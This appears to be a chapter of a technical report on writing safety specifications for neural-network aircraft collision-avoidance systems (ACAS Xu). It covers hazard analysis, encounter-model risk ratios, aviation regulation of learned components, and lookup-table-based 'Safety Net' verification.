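The entry points deserve more attention than they receive in the *Reluplex* properties. In their 2025 survey, Katz and colleagues describe what each sensor provides. A transponder reply gives the intruder's altitude in coarse steps, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance. Direction is estimated from small differences in the received signal, with errors that persist from one moment to the next. Many aircraft also broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, but a collision-avoidance system must validate these reports by interrogating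 the transponder before relying on them. This rule is effectively a trust boundary. A property that begins "if the intruder is 8,000 feet away" actually applies when the tracker estimates that distance, which can differ from the true distance.

### What the two problems share

Lists of threats and properties are never complete. Meier and colleagues say it is impossible to find every threat in one pass, and recommend repeating threat modelling as the application changes. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against looking for one perfect representation of a system, because different representations may expose different problems.

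Both kinds of list also depend on assumptions that go out of date. Katz and colleagues explain, for example, that the design of TCAS rests on assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that suited the 1990s, and that conditions have since changed. A property written for 1990s traffic could still be true of the software but be of little use now.

The third thing they share is the need for people who know the domain. An outsider might propose a property that sounds cautious but that a good network would violate, such as requiring a network that alerts at one distance to alert at every shorter distance. Suppose two aircraft are closing head-on at 1,300 feet per second and will lose vertical separation in 20 seconds. An intruder 26,000 feet away arrives just as vertical separation is lost, so an alert makes sense. An intruder 10,000 feet away has passed after eight seconds, while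 still safely above or below, so no alert is needed.

### How traffic differs from an attacker

Most pilots also want to avoid a collision. If a network wrongly advises COC in a tiny region of its inputs, ordinary traffic will seldom enter that region, but an attacker who knew about it would steer for it. Meier and colleagues define a threat broadly enough to include accidents ("malicious or otherwise"), but much of their procedure's value comes from imagining what an attacker wants, which helps little when the intruder is an inattentive student pilot.

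Formal verification is closer to security analysis than to the analysis of ordinary traffic, because one counterexample is enough to violate a property, however rarely an aircraft would encounter it. A list of failed properties is therefore little use for judging risk until someone works out how often the failing inputs occur.

The designers of ACAS X started from the statistics of real encounters. Security engineers cannot do this in the same way, because attackers change their behaviour in response to a defence. Collisions are too rare to provide much data. The survey puts mid-air collisions of jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours, which is one every eight or nine years at today's 75 million hours a year. Analysts therefore simulate encounters, and estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carries it.

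The input space is also small. Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers with known limits, whereas a web application accepts text and files of almost any kind. An engineer could divide the whole space into boxes and either assign each box a set of acceptable advisories or mark it as deliberately left open. She might still assign the wrong advisory, but she would know that she had skipped no part of the space, which no threat model of a web application can guarantee. This advantage doesn't extend to hazards that the five numbers leave out, such as terrain, a third aircraft or a garbled transponder reply. The list of those hazards is as open-ended as a list of security threats.

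The adversary can be a real attacker, since researchers have demonstrated radio attacks on current collision-avoidance equipment. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists security among the established lines of research on these systems. Anyone who can feed false signals to the tracker controls at least some of the network's inputs, so encounter statistics are no longer reassuring. Proving more properties of the network would not help much, because a network that responds perfectly to a false intruder still turns the aircraft for no reason. For these attacks, engineers need a threat model that describes the attacker, and most of the defences belong where signals enter the system.

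Threat modelling is a useful reminder that somebody has to decide what could go wrong. For the ordinary case, where nobody is attacking the system, safety engineers have older methods that fit better.

### Hazard analysis

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to an accident when outside conditions are unfavourable. Aerospace engineers usually begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what the aircraft and each of its systems must do, ask how each function could fail, and grade the consequences. Under certification rules, the grade determines how strictly they must develop and check the system.

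A *fault tree* starts from one bad event and works down to its causes. For an NMAC, the first level might be that the aircraft are on a collision course AND no escape manoeuvre works. The second condition then splits into two causes: the system gives no adequate advisory OR the pilot does not follow it. Engineers continue until they reach causes whose probability they can estimate, then combine the probabilities.

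Fault trees suit parts that break, but a neural network computes the same function throughout its service life. It can advise a left turn into an intruder even when every component is working as designed. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson bases System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the premise that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed.

In STPA, engineers describe a system as controllers that send commands to the things they control and get feedback from them. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, applied the method to TCAS in five steps. She listed the hazards, derived safety constraints from them, drew the control structure (air traffic controller, pilot, TCAS, aircraft), identified commands that could lead to a hazard, and then looked for their possible causes. A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing,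 wrong, too late, or stopped too soon.

Leveson's list of hazards is broader than the ten *Reluplex* properties. It includes an NMAC, a controlled manoeuvre into the ground, loss of control, and interference with the aircraft's other safety systems, with ground-based air traffic control, or with a controller's safety-related instructions. To keep the example short, she analysed only the NMAC.

The last step identifies causes that a map of advisories would not show. TCAS gives no advisories within 500 feet of the ground, to avoid disturbing landings, and its design assumes that the crew switches it on before take-off. If a pilot restarts it in the air and the altitude defaults to zero, it gives no advisories until it receives an altimeter reading. The ACAS Xu networks may have a similar problem. They need a previous advisory, and a system that has just restarted in the middle of a turn has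 none. If it defaults to COC, it selects a network for a situation the aircraft is not in.

Leveson compared her results with a fault tree that MITRE, a research organisation, had built for the Federal Aviation Administration. It had nearly 300 boxes for the NMAC hazard alone, and she thought it the best she had seen for such a system. It still omitted the factors behind the 2002 collision over Lake Constance, where TCAS and the ground controller gave a pilot conflicting instructions and the pilot followed the controller. STPA routinely checks for such conflicts. The comparison is not neutral, because Leveson developed STPA, and she concedes that she knew about the accident and MITRE's analysts did not. It is stronger evidence that a careful analysis can miss the causes of a fatal accident than that STPA would have found them.

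Harkleroad (2013), reviewing STPA for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, concluded more modestly that the method is qualitative and belongs mainly in early design, though it could also help ensure that later risk calculations cover the right hazards. It would do roughly the same for a property list. ICAO (2024), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has since issued guidance on STPA.

### A hazard analysis for a neural flight controller

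*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a planned flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation behind a piloted leader. A run-time assurance system would monitor the network's commands and alter them when needed to keep the aircraft apart and inside the test range. A safety pilot would be on board.

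They listed five kinds of accident, from death or injury to a failed mission, and six hazards, each with a matching constraint. For the hazard "aircraft violates minimum separation", the constraint is that the aircraft must keep minimum separation. Some hazards came from earlier studies of piloted and unpiloted aircraft flying together. Another came from a rule that an automatic system for preventing crashes into the ground must not harm the pilot or the aircraft during a recovery. Interviews produced fourteen further scenarios, such as losing GPS or flying through the leader's jet wash.

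Some of the resulting requirements are precise enough for a computer to check. For example, when the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail, and the wingman should be in the half-circle behind the leader. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as a soft constraint, which they use in training the network but do not strictly enforce. The run-time assurance enforces the hard limit on separation. Their design does not require proving the network safe, but someone still has to choose the minimum distance and show that the monitor can maintain it.

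They also assume an environment without adversaries, although their scenarios include a malicious actor taking control of an aircraft. The assumption is probably fair for a test over a military range, but it would need re-examining before anyone flew the system elsewhere.

*CoDANN II*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, includes a functional hazard assessment for a neural network that detects other aircraft visually.

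### From a collision to a property

The same method can produce properties for ACAS Xu. The loss is a mid-air collision and the hazard is an NMAC. The command is the network's advisory, and it can be unsafe in the four ways Leveson lists. Her category of wrong commands covers needless reversals, but they deserve their own entry because the designers of ACAS X penalise them separately:

- **Missing:** the aircraft are on course for an NMAC and the network advises COC.
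- **Wrong direction:** the network advises a turn that brings them closer.
- **Too late:** the network advises the right turn when it can no longer prevent the NMAC.
- **Stopped too soon:** the network returns to COC before the aircraft are safe.
- **Needlessly reversed:** the network switches from right to left, or back, without good reason.

The *Reluplex* properties cover this list unevenly. φ3 and φ4 concern missing advisories, and φ5 and φ9 concern direction. The other six concern unnecessary alerts, which matter for other hazards, such as disrupting air traffic control, but do not lead directly to an NMAC. None of the ten sets a useful deadline.

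To write a property for the missing advisory, an engineer has to turn "on course for an NMAC" into numbers. The figures that follow are an illustration and come from no published specification. Suppose the aircraft meet head-on, each flying at 600 to 700 feet per second, so that the gap closes at 1,200 to 1,400 feet per second. Using the earlier formula for a strong turn, an ownship flying at 600 feet per second needs

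t = √(2 · 500 / (600 · 0.0524)) ≈ 5.6 seconds

to move 500 feet sideways. Against an intruder at 700 feet per second, it must start the turn about 7,300 feet away. A faster ownship moves aside sooner but also closes faster, and the answer is nearly the same. Adding a small margin gives 8,000 feet as the last acceptable distance.

The upper limit follows from how often the network runs. The gap shrinks by at most 1,400 feet between one advisory and the next. If the property covers distances from 8,000 to 9,400 feet, every encounter of this kind puts at least one run of the network inside the region. The whole property is then:

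- 8,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 9,400;
- −0.02 ≤ θ ≤ 0.02;
- ψ within 0.02 of π or of −π;
- both speeds from 600 to 700;
- τ of 0, 1 or 5 seconds, with any previous advisory (15 networks);
- required output: strong left or strong right has the lowest score.

With these bounds, two aircraft that flew straight on would pass within 300 feet of each other. The property leaves out τ = 10 because they would pass in under eight seconds, before losing vertical separation. It excludes weak turns because a weak turn from 8,000 feet gains only about 300 feet. And it needs two boxes for the heading, since π and −π are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the scale. (φ3 covers only the end near π, so it omits intruders whose heading is slightly to the other side of head-on.)

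This property also sets a deadline, so it covers late advisories as well as missing ones. But the deadline is valid only if the aircraft starts turning almost at once. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to respond. In that time the gap could close by another 7,000 feet, which would move the deadline from 8,000 feet to 15,000. The shorter distance may be right for an unmanned aircraft that obeys its advisories automatically, but a verifier can check the property with either distance and would not detect a wrong choice.

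A property that requires the network to advise strong right when the intruder is on the left also needs to limit the intruder's heading, because an intruder that starts on the left can pass on the right. At θ = 0.01, the intruder is 80 to 94 feet to the left of the ownship's path. If its heading can differ from head-on by 0.02 radians, it can drift about 100 feet to the right before the aircraft meet, which is enough to pass on the right. Limiting the heading to within 0.005 radians of head-on reduces the maximum drift to 25 feet, so the intruder must pass on the left. With that limit, strong right is the better turn everywhere in the region for θ from 0.01 to 0.02. A strong left would cross in front of the intruder and could leave as little as 410 feet of separation.

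Cofer (2023) reports that a collision-avoidance network, which he and two colleagues checked with a verifier, does not turn the ownship away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. He classes this omission as unintended behaviour, a judgement that requires someone to have decided what the network should do in that situation.

### What a single run cannot express

An open-loop property can partly cover an advisory that stops too soon, because the previous advisory selects the network. After a strong right, the network should not return to COC while the aircraft would still pass within 500 feet of each other on their present courses. If both fly straight, the passing distance is

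d = ρ · |v_int · sin(ψ − θ) + v_own · sin θ| / √(v_own² + v_int² − 2 · v_own · v_int · cos ψ)

The condition d < 500 depends on all five inputs together, so the region is not a box. An engineer can approximate it with many small boxes, but this requires more queries. However, she cannot require the network to hold a turn for six seconds, because its inputs don't record how long the turn has lasted.

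Needless reversals are even harder to rule out with a property. A property that forbids a left turn after a right turn would be easy to write but dangerous. Leveson reports that TCAS's developers added reversals surprisingly late, when they realised that the other aircraft might not follow its own advisory, as happened over Lake Constance. φ9 requires a reversal. Whether a reversal is needless depends on what the intruder has done since the last advisory, and a single run of the network uses only the present positions.

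A network could also satisfy such a property and still reverse its advice. Suppose it advises strong right, then COC, then strong left. On the third run the previous advisory is COC, so the network's input doesn't include the right turn, and no rule about consecutive advisories applies. Each of the three advisories might be acceptable for its own input, even though the ownship weaves and gains almost no distance from the intruder.

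For the same reason, the head-on property cannot guarantee the final separation of 500 feet. It guarantees one strong turn in time, but the separation also depends on five or six further runs continuing that turn, which only a closed-loop property can require.

### Kinds of specification

Input-output properties are one of several kinds of specification. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the kinds that researchers had used, explicitly or not. Six of them have a clear use for collision-avoidance controllers. The examples are not from the paper.

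| Kind | Example for collision avoidance |
|---|---|
| System-level | the aircraft never have an NMAC |
| Input-output relation | φ1 to φ10, or the head-on property above |
| Robustness | a small change in the inputs does not change the advisory |
| Semantic invariance | mirroring the encounter swaps left and right in the advisory |
| Monotonicity | a faster intruder, all else equal, never improves the score for COC |
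| Assumptions about inputs | the encounters resemble those in recorded traffic |

The rest are fairness, coverage targets for testing, rules about behaviour over time, and requirements on the training algorithm. Fairness has little to do with aircraft, but a ban on weaving would need a rule about behaviour over time.

A monotonicity property needs to be justified by how aircraft fly before anyone relies on it. The example in the table is false when a higher speed would carry the intruder safely past before the vertical gap closes, although it sounds plausible. Seshia and colleagues illustrate monotonicity with loan applications, where a higher income should never hurt the applicant's chances, but few quantities in an encounter behave so simply.

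They also divide specifications by how many behaviours one has to examine to find a violation. One behaviour is enough for a *trace property*, while a *hyperproperty* requires comparing two or more. Mirror symmetry is a hyperproperty, because one can only tell whether an advisory of strong right is symmetrical by comparing it with the advisory for the mirrored encounter. In principle, properties of pairs are not much harder to verify than trace properties.

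Weaving, by contrast, is visible in one encounter, so a ban on it is a trace property of the encounter, even though no single run of the network can violate it. Checking the ban requires examining a sequence of runs, together with a model of how the aircraft move.

Seshia and colleagues note that engineers can usually specify what a whole system must do, but that specifying its components can be harder. For example, an emergency braking system must keep a car more than a set distance from any obstacle while the car is moving. They consider a formal specification for a network that recognises obstacles in camera images very hard and perhaps impossible to write, because nobody can define "looks like a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Collision-avoidance networks are easier to specify because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and the requirement to avoid an NMAC uses the same quantities.

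In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) propose closing the gap by working backwards. Their method starts with the set of safe outcomes, calculates which inputs to the last component lead to them, and requires the component before it to produce only those inputs. For ACAS Xu, the last stage is the flight of the two aircraft, so the calculation would start from "no NMAC" and work back through their motion to find the advisories that are still acceptable in each state. The result depends on what the intruder may do in the meantime.

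Rueß and Burton also separate three requirements for safe operation: the system does what it should under foreseeable conditions, what it should do has been specified properly, and it causes no unacceptable harm. A verifier can help with the first. When φ2 failed on 35 networks and the people who wrote it decided that the networks were acceptable, the second requirement had not been met, and the verifier could not detect that.

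## Requirements from aviation regulators and flight operations

Hazard analysis lists events that must not happen, but the bodies that approve collision-avoidance systems mostly work with frequencies. They want to know how much rarer near mid-air collisions become when aircraft carry the system, and how much it disrupts flights that were never in danger. Engineers estimate both by simulating large numbers of encounters, and the estimates do not convert easily into properties that a verifier can check.

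### Encounter models and the risk ratio

An *encounter model* is a probabilistic model of how aircraft behave when they are close together. According to a survey by Katz and colleagues, engineers took nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, picked out the encounters and fitted two statistical models to them. One gives the probability of each starting situation, and the other the probability of each change from one moment to the next. Both must preserve correlations between variables. For example, aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, so a model that sampled altitude and speed independently would generate encounters that rarely occur.

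A simulator draws a starting situation, moves both aircraft forward step by step and records whether they have an NMAC. Running the simulation with and without the system gives the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = (probability of an NMAC with the system) / (probability of an NMAC without it)

Suppose 100,000 simulated encounters produce 2,000 NMACs without the system and 250 with it, giving a risk ratio of 250 / 2,000 = 0.125. Suppose also that 210 of the 250 were among the original 2,000, and the other 40 come from encounters in which the aircraft would have passed safely without any advisory. The system has then prevented 1,790 NMACs and caused 40. An engineer choosing properties would want to look at those 40 first, but the risk ratio doesn't show them separately.

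TCAS reduces risk eightfold when one aircraft is equipped, a risk ratio of 0.125. When both aircraft carry it and follow its advisories, risk falls by a factor of about 62 in simulation studies, a ratio of 0.016. Julian and colleagues' NMAC rates for the ACAS Xu prototypes instead compare the networks with the table. The ratio of those two rates is 0.986, which suggests that compression did no harm on average, but it is not a risk ratio because neither rate is the risk without a system.

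A risk ratio also depends on the mix of traffic. A system might have a ratio of 0.05 against intruders that fly straight and 0.4 against intruders that turn at the last moment. If straight flyers account for 90% of the NMACs that would happen without the system, its overall ratio is 0.085. If they account for half, the same system has a ratio of 0.225. For new kinds of aircraft, there may be too few radar tracks to determine the mix, in which case experts have to estimate it.

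Estimating the probability of rare events by plain simulation takes a lot of computation. If a near mid-air collision (NMAC) has a probability of one in a billion, the simulation needs billions of encounters. Engineers therefore use *importance sampling*, in which they draw dangerous encounters more often than they occur in traffic and give each one less weight in the total. For example, if the simulator draws an encounter a thousand times too often, that encounter gets a thousandth of the weight.

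Flight tests are more useful for checking the simulator than the system. The developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters, far too few to measure a small probability, and used the data to correct their models and find faults. They later flew the system across the United States for nine months of ordinary operations, and changed the tracker and the traffic alerts (which warn of a nearby aircraft without advising a manoeuvre) as a result.

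### Alert rates and pilots' trust

A system that advised a manoeuvre in every encounter might achieve a good risk ratio, but nobody would fly with it. Engineers call how well a system fits into normal flying its *operational suitability*. They measure it mainly by the *alert rate*, the frequency of alerts in encounters that were not dangerous. They also count alerts that demand a large change in climb or descent, reversals, and crossings, in which an alert sends the aircraft through the intruder's altitude before the two have passed. Katz and colleagues stress that reversals and crossings must be infrequent for pilots to keep trusting the system.

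Dangerous encounters are so rare that even an accurate system produces mostly needless alerts. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 would end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and the system alerts in that one and in 3% of the rest. It then gives about 31 alerts per 1,000 encounters, and 30 of them are unnecessary.

Distrust affects safety too. Take a system with a risk ratio of 0.125 when pilots follow every advisory. If they ignore one advisory in five, regardless of the danger, a fifth of the encounters go as they would have without the system, and the ratio rises to

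0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3.

A competing system with a worse ratio of 0.15 but fewer needless alerts, whose pilots ignore only one advisory in twenty, ends up at 0.19 and is safer in use. An unmanned aircraft that follows advisories automatically avoids this effect, but its needless turns still disturb air traffic controllers and other traffic.

No calculation can determine how many needless alerts are worth accepting to prevent one NMAC. The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months repeatedly adjusting and simulating the logic. The balance had to satisfy the FAA, its European counterparts, equipment makers and pilots' associations, and the penalties in the reward function reflect what was negotiated. Researchers have developed methods that use such groups' preferences to infer the balance they want. A safety property about alerting also implies a balance between needless alerts and prevented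 NMACs, but usually nobody has negotiated it.

### Good policies that break sensible rules

A cautious engineer might formalise "the system must never miss an alert" as a rule that the system must alert whenever an NMAC is possible within 20 seconds, but this rule would require alerts even when an NMAC is unlikely. Suppose an intruder is flying parallel to the ownship, one nautical mile to the side and 2,000 feet ahead, with both aircraft at 600 feet per second. If the intruder turned towards the ownship at 3 degrees per second and kept turning, it would be within 500 feet after 20 seconds, so the rule would require an alert even while the intruder was flying straight. ACAS X treats such a turn as possible but improbable, and it can wait because it will run again a second later and can respond if the turn begins.

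Waiting can be the best choice even when two aircraft are converging. In a simplified example with three choices, Katz and colleagues show that the optimal policy is to do nothing when both aircraft are in level flight at almost the same altitude and still some distance apart. The intruder may drift up or down, and until it is clear which, a climb is as likely to be wrong as a descent. This policy would violate a property that requires an alert whenever converging aircraft are at about the same altitude, and changing the policy to satisfy the property could make it worse.

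A third case arises with two intruders. ACAS X scores the advisories separately for each intruder, takes each advisory's worst score, and picks the advisory whose worst score is best. Suppose lower scores are better, and the scores for an intruder on the left are 9 for a left turn, 5 for COC and 1 for a right turn, while those for an intruder on the right are 1, 5 and 9. The worst scores are then 9, 5 and 9, so the system selects COC and the ownship flies straight on with an aircraft close on either side. The network still satisfied a property like φ5 for the left intruder and its mirror image for the right one.

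A missing alert can still be an error. A property about alerting should therefore cover only states in which an alert is right under any reasonable balance. The head-on property derived earlier is meant to do this.

### Averages and guarantees

A required risk ratio r can be written as

Σ p(e) · n(e) ≤ r · Σ p(e) · n₀(e)

where p(e) is the probability of encounter e, n(e) is 1 if it ends in an NMAC with the system and 0 if not, and n₀(e) is the same without the system. The sums run over all encounters. Compare this with the form of a property, "for all x in X, N(x) is in Y". The first is a limit on a weighted total, so a failure in one encounter can be offset by a success in another. No single encounter passes or fails, and many different networks could meet the limit while failing in different places. To turn it into properties, someone has to decide *which* failures to allow, and the ratio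 contains no information about that.

Simulation can cover things that an input-output property omits, such as sensor errors, slow pilots and long sequences of advisories, and it estimates how often failures occur. But it can easily miss a small region of inputs where the network is faulty. Suppose a network gives a disastrous advisory in one encounter out of ten million. If engineers simulate 1.5 million encounters, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, they have about an 86% chance of missing the fault. If they see no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about two in a million.

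A verifier that finished its search would find that region. Unlike a risk ratio, a proof stays valid when traffic patterns change.

A proof can be used to bound the risk ratio. Suppose someone proved that, with the system in use, no NMAC can occur in a set of encounters that accounts for 90% of NMACs without it. If the system also caused no new NMACs elsewhere, the risk ratio would be at most 0.1. The 90% would still come from an encounter model, and the proof would have to cover whole encounters instead of single runs of the network.

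### Operating rules that hold for every input

Some requirements from flight operations are absolute, and these translate well into safety properties. When both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses its advisory first and sends the other a message, such as "Do Not Turn Left". The other must then choose a compatible advisory. ACAS X enforces this by adding a large penalty to incompatible advisories, and it discourages descents near the ground in the same way.

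A large penalty is not quite a prohibition. Let the penalty be C, with low scores winning. After "Do Not Turn Left", both left turns have C added to their scores, but a left turn could still win if its original score were low enough. COC is always compatible, so it is sufficient that the score for COC never exceeds the score for either left turn by C or more. This is an ordinary input-output property:

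for all inputs x, COC(x) − LEFT(x) < C

for the weak and the strong left turn alike. If it holds for every input, it also holds for a weighted average over several guesses about the intruder's position, which is what ACAS Xu uses. It requires no opinion about which encounters are dangerous, and an engineer could check it over the whole input space. None of the ten *Reluplex* properties concerns coordination.

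### Rules for learned components in late 2026

Collision avoidance logic has an unusual route to approval. Committees of RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, publish the logic as part of a standard, which for ACAS X includes computer code. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, then tell manufacturers how to implement it. Most of the debate about whether the logic is safe takes place in the committees, which consider simulation results, and a manufacturer mainly has to show that its equipment conforms to the standard. A manufacturer that replaced the standard's lookup tables with a neural network would reopen the question of whether the logic is safe, under machine learning rules that the regulators have not finished writing.

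The FAA released the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024 (FAA 2024 slides), and that version still seems to be current. In it, the agency acknowledges that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. It plans to keep existing regulations where they work. These already require any aircraft system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and they make the designer responsible for showing that it does. The FAA also separates *learned* AI, which is fixed before use and includes the ACAS Xu networks, from *learning* AI, which changes in service. In a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA states that each updated version of an AI system must go through safety assurance again, so a developer who retrains a network to fix one region has to recheck all the others.

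EASA's concept paper goes into more detail and describes a W-shaped development process. Conventional aviation software development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements through design to code, then back up through tests at each level. The W adds a second V in the middle for collecting data, training the model and verifying what it has learned. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write that an applicant must provide measurable limits on how the network performs on inputs outside its training data, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour throughout its operating range, including under unusual conditions. They add that no finite set of tests can meet these requirements alone.

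The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which people may have little or no part during the flight. An unmanned aircraft that follows ACAS Xu advisories without a remote pilot's approval would probably count as advanced automation.

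The concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are following more slowly. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the comment period on the first proposal had closed, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

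The engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the technical standard together, as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their presentation on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

The draft, which would be the first standard for neural networks in aviation, covers only models that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze. The ACAS Xu prototypes fit that description, since the table supplied the labels. Aviation also grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety, and the first issue of the standard covers nothing above level C. Christensen and colleagues write that an incorrect ACAS X advisory could have catastrophic consequences. If an applicant's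 hazard assessment led to the same conclusion, the standard would not apply to the ACAS Xu network, which verification researchers have studied more than any other, unless independent safeguards around it lowered the level it had to meet.

### Traceability and unintended behaviour

*Traceability* means that engineers can follow each requirement down to the design and code that implement it, and each piece of code back up to a requirement. In conventional software, for example, they can trace a rule against advisories near the ground to a specific altitude check in the code. Tracing upward matters as much because it exposes code that no requirement calls for. Goodloe's NASA paper, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes how testing supports traceability. For the most critical software, tests must make every decision in the program evaluate to both true and false,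 and must exercise every condition within each decision.

A network has nothing comparable to follow, because none of the 300 hidden units in an ACAS Xu network implements "turn right when the intruder is on the left" on its own. Researchers have proposed requiring tests that activate every unit, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. The six tests that the earlier toy network passed support his view, since they activate both of its hidden units but miss its fault.

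Engineers can still trace requirements to the network's behaviour by linking each requirement to properties and each property to a proof. Goodloe's condition is an *actionable specification*, one precise enough to separate right outputs from wrong ones. He thinks such specifications are scarce for machine learning, and that this is why so many researchers verify the same few properties. He considers ACAS Xu an exception because engineers already know how to build collision-avoidance systems by conventional means. That is true of the system as a whole, but knowing how to build it does not by itself determine the correct advisory for each input, as the dispute over φ2 showed.

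Regulators also ask for an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the component must work as expected. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the domain also guides the choice of training data. The obvious way to define it for a collision-avoidance network is to set a lower and an upper limit for each input, but these limits allow combinations that never occur and don't cover sensor quality or a second intruder. Narrowing the domain makes proofs easier, but the proofs then cover fewer conditions. For example, HCAS, a simplified open-source relative of ACAS Xu, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so even a proof that covered its whole domain would not show how the network behaves at 210.

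The requirement to show no unintended behaviour is the hardest to meet, because a list of properties like the one in *Reluplex* leaves most inputs unconstrained. To meet it in full, an applicant would need a set of acceptable advisories for every input in the domain. EASA (2026) conceded in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that engineers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down step by step.

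Regulators thus decide what kinds of evidence an applicant must bring, and leave most of the content to the applicant.

| Demand | What the applicant still has to choose |
|---|---|
| Perform the intended function | which advisories are acceptable in which encounters |
| Work throughout the operational design domain | the limits of the domain, and what happens when an aircraft leaves it |
| Trace behaviour to requirements | how to divide "avoid an NMAC" into requirements on single advisories |
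| Behave stably | how large a change in the input must leave the advisory unchanged, and where the advisory ought to switch |
| Show no unintended behaviour | what counts as unintended wherever no requirement applies |

These choices can go wrong without anyone breaking a rule. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., the first mid-air collision involving a jet transport anywhere in nine years. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended.

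An applicant who cannot write down an acceptable advisory for every input may prefer to take a complete set from an existing lookup table. Christensen and colleagues do this in a design called a Safety Net. They use the table as the specification and store a correction wherever the network's output differs from it.

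## Using the lookup table or its data as the specification

The simplest complete specification requires the network to give the lookup table's advisory in every state. This rule would have settled the dispute over φ2, because anyone could look up whether the table advises COC for a slow intruder ten miles away.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the Safety Net in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They object that the ten *Reluplex* properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard and are not enough for certification, whereas the lookup tables are part of the standard.

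Networks trained on the table come close to this specification but do not meet it. Christensen and colleagues report that the two networks Damour and colleagues selected matched the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of states. These rates need careful interpretation because most states are easy. Beyond 10,000 feet, the table gives COC in 95% of states, so a network that always gave COC at that range would match it 95% of the time. Within 5,000 feet, the table gives a strong left in 38% of states, a strong right in 36% and COC in only 15%, and the networks matched it less often there. At very short range, the five scores are also close together, so a small error in one can change the advisory.

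### How a Safety Net works

The method has five steps:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Use a verifier to check that the network gives no other advisory anywhere in the box.
4. If the check fails, copy the table's entries for that box into a store.
5. In flight, look up the current input in the store first. If it lies in a stored box, use the table's entries. Otherwise, run the network.

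For example, a table whose only input is distance might give a strong left at 5,000 and 6,000 feet and COC at 7,000 and 8,000. The network must then give a strong left everywhere between 5,000 and 6,000 feet, but it may give either advisory between 6,000 and 7,000. A network that switches to COC at 6,400 feet passes every check, while one that switches at 5,900 feet fails in the 5,000-to-6,000-foot box, which then goes into the store.

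Damour and colleagues did this for τ = 0, with the ownship at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. That left three inputs, distance, direction and heading, which they divided into 304,000 boxes. The table had a single advisory in 87% of them. A fast program called DeepPoly checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes. It overestimates the range of outputs a network can produce, so it can prove agreement but not disagreement. Two slower verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, then ran on the undecided boxes for 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network.

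The stated reason for fixing the speeds is that these values are the worst case "most of the time" and that slower aircraft lead to similar decisions. This is a reasonable engineering assumption, but it isn't proved. Covering all the speeds in the table would take 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same pace, the slower verifiers would have needed eight to ten months for one value of τ. Today's verifiers would probably take days.

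The stores are small, at 162 kB and 39 kB according to Christensen and colleagues, or about 4 kB each according to the original paper's text. The figures for the networks are harder to believe. Christensen and colleagues report 122 MB for the design with 50 units per layer, but 45 networks with six such layers have about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 MB. Pagetti (2023), one of the designers, gives 3 MB in her slides.

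Damour and colleagues did not release their code, but Christensen and colleagues have published an open-source version for HCAS and for VCAS, its counterpart for climbs and descents. They replaced the boxes with a simpler check that runs the network at every grid point and stores each point where its output differs from the table.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds covered | both aircraft at 200 feet per second | climb and descent rates up to 100 feet per second |
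| τ | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds | 0 to 40 seconds |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The networks were trained and tested on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it is sensible here because the networks have to compress a table whose entries are all known and do not have to generalise.

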